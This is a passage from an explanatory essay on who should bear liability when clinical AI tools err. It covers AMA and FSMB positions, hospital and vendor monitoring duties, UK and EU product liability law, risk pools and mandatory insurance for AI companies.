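Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants protection for physicians who use AI products as intended. A doctor could then be safe from liability whether she followed a wrong output or rejected a correct one, and the law would give her little reason to check either. The protection would depend on what "as intended" means. A company could write instructions telling doctors to verify every output independently, and almost no busy doctor would qualify. A sensible law would protect a physician who checked the output as well as her time and information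 allowed, whatever she then decided.

The AMA's other demands are easier to support. It wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, in Medical Economics, reports that one speaker at the panel told physicians they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes, so they need developers to disclose exactly what their tools can and can't do.

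### Who resists, and who would rather monitor less

The FSMB comes closest to directly opposing the AMA's position, because its 2024 guidance holds physicians ultimately responsible. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that the guidance creates a new duty for physicians and makes them solely liable, while the AMA believes in shared liability. Cohen was surprised that the boards put so much emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly.

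Hospitals and device makers have focused on the related question of who must monitor a system once it is in use. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do it, Bettelheim reports, because they struggle to find flaws in systems whose workings they can't see. In a February 2026 letter, the American Hospital Association similarly asked the federal health department for risk-based monitoring standards for AI devices. It also wants AI vendors that handle patients' information to meet the same privacy and security standards as hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations*. But it warned in the same letter against new rules that duplicate existing ones.

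AdvaMed, the trade group for American device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

Hospitals and vendors would each prefer that someone else did more of the monitoring, and both have a point. A hospital can't inspect a model's internal workings, and a vendor can't see which patients later proved to have a bleed unless the hospital tells it. Monitoring for automation bias needs data from both, including how often clinicians accept wrong outputs. If the law made only the vendor liable for poor monitoring, hospitals would have little reason to supply patient outcomes. Vendors could keep faults reported by one customer from the others if only the hospital were liable.

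### Treating AI as a product in Britain

The Medical Protection Society wants Britain to treat AI like other products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act makes a producer strictly liable for injuries caused by a defective product, meaning one less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. Its drafters had physical goods in mind, and it is unclear whether software that a hospital uses over the internet counts as a product.

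Polish Express, a news site for Poles in Britain, describes two of the society's hypothetical cases. In one, AI misses a lung tumour on a chest X-ray, and the doctor who trusted the result is blamed when the cancer grows untreated. In the other, a doctor follows a wrong recommendation to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, and the patient ends up in intensive care with severe bleeding. Sarah Townley, a doctor at the society, warns that the gap between technology and the law is widening. The government and the NHS are considering the society's recommendations.

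Bringing software clearly within the Act would be an improvement, because the patient could then claim directly from the company without proving carelessness. The Act would also stop the company from using its licence to exclude liability to her. But both cases could still fail. People aren't entitled to expect a screening tool to find every tumour, so the patient would need to show that this one performed worse than it should have or that its display was misleading. The warfarin case is stronger if the software ignored a blood result it had received, because nobody would expect a safe dosing tool to do that.

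The society would benefit if costs moved from the doctors it defends to software companies. It also somewhat overstates the financial risk to doctors employed by the NHS, whose hospitals pay for their negligence. The more serious risk is that hospitals will keep paying for errors that only the companies can correct.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has already made the change that the society wants. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 product liability law, expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Pharmaceutical and device companies that build AI into their devices, apps or patient programmes count as manufacturers under the directive, as Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains.

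The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product is defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. Once the AI Act's provisions on automation bias apply, a company that ignores them could therefore find it harder to defend itself.

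Two further rules limit defences that companies have used elsewhere. A company can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. It also can't pay that person less because somebody else, such as a radiologist, contributed to the harm, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. Under these rules, the licence in the Alabama case would have been a much weaker defence.

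Courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. This matters more for automation bias than any rule about evidence, because researchers have shown for decades that people use automated advice without checking it fully. In countries that still allow the defence, a company could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it would have difficulty claiming that automation bias was unknown.

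The directive therefore gives designers a reason to prevent errors they can foresee, but it leaves claims against clinicians and hospitals to national law, which many countries have not adapted. A World Health Organization survey of Europe, described by Becker's Hospital Review, found only four countries with liability standards for AI errors. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people bring negligence claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025. A hospital may also take on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies a system, for example by retraining a model in a way that changes its risks. That encourages hospitals to test such changes properly, but it might discourage them from adapting a model that fits their patients badly.

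### Risk pooling

Even a well-designed liability rule leaves the patient's family to bring a case, which can take years. Smith proposes a risk pool, in which everyone with a duty of care in designing, deploying and using an AI system contributes to a fund for the patients it harms. She prefers one pool for each system, to keep the arrangement transparent and simple. The parties would set up the pool before anyone used the system, giving designers and clinicians a chance to discuss the system's risks.

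A pool could pay patients without proof of fault. Smith claims only that a pool could relieve an injured patient of much of the burden of bringing a negligence claim, and she leaves room for a court to examine the parties' legal positions after the patient has claimed. New Zealand has paid for many medical injuries without proof of negligence since the 1970s, so the general idea can work. Someone would still have to decide whether the software contributed to an injury or the disease would have caused it anyway, and for the missed bleed that would be almost as hard for a pool as for a court.

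Smith accepts that a pool doesn't itself make AI safer but expects it to give companies and clinicians a financial incentive to be careful. That incentive depends on how the pool sets contributions. Suppose 50 hospitals use the head-scan software and it causes two injuries a year, which together cost £1.4 million. The company pays four-sevenths of this, and the hospitals split the remaining £600,000 equally, at £12,000 each. If one hospital spent £10,000 on longer reading times and eliminated its average share of the injuries, the pool would save £28,000 a year. The hospitals' combined contributions would fall by £12,000, but the careful hospital's own contribution would fall by only £240.

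The pool could set each hospital's contribution by things it can measure every month, such as reading times, local test results and how often clinicians switch from a right answer to a wrong AI output. A hospital that allowed eight minutes for each scan might pay £12,000 less than one that allowed five, which would more than cover the £10,000 it spent. The pool would also have to audit these figures, because hospitals would otherwise have a reason to improve them without improving their practice. Charging each hospital for its own injuries wouldn't work, because with two injuries a year among 50 hospitals, each has one about every 25 years and its record would mostly reflect luck.

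### Insurance carried by AI companies

Liability does little good if the liable company can't pay. A start-up with a few hundred thousand pounds in the bank would go bankrupt over one missed bleed, and its investors would lose no more than they had put in. Mandatory insurance, which the AMA wants, would guarantee some money for patients and make the company pay for its risks every year through the premium.

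Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, and Utah is considering shared liability, according to Tanner. Anderson sees this as a possible sign that more technology companies will accept part of the liability, particularly for systems that act partly on their own. The arrangement makes most sense for such systems because, if software renews a prescription without a doctor's decision, the patient has no doctor's negligence to prove.

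When software only advises a doctor, the software company's insurance protects patients less than it appears to, because the insurer pays only if the company is liable. If a licence or an indemnification clause has moved the liability to the hospital, a harmed patient's family will depend on the hospital's cover, even if the company holds a £10 million policy. Legislators who make insurance compulsory therefore also need to decide what the company is liable for.

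Insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the head-scan company owes £400,000 for each injury, but its insurer pays everything above the first £100,000. Testing on blurred scans still costs £100,000 a year and prevents one injury every two years, so it now saves the company only £50,000 a year in damages. The company would break even if the insurer lowered its premium by £50,000 a year for doing the tests. The insurer could afford that because the tests would save it £150,000 a year in claims.

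To offer such a discount, an insurer needs to know which designs lead clinicians into error. Claims won't show this for years, since few cases have reached court. In the meantime, the insurer could ask for the results of tests in which clinicians use the product with some wrong outputs planted, and charge less when clinicians catch more of them. It could likewise ask hospitals for their reading times and override records. A company that had tested only its model's accuracy would pay the higher premium until it had such test results to show.
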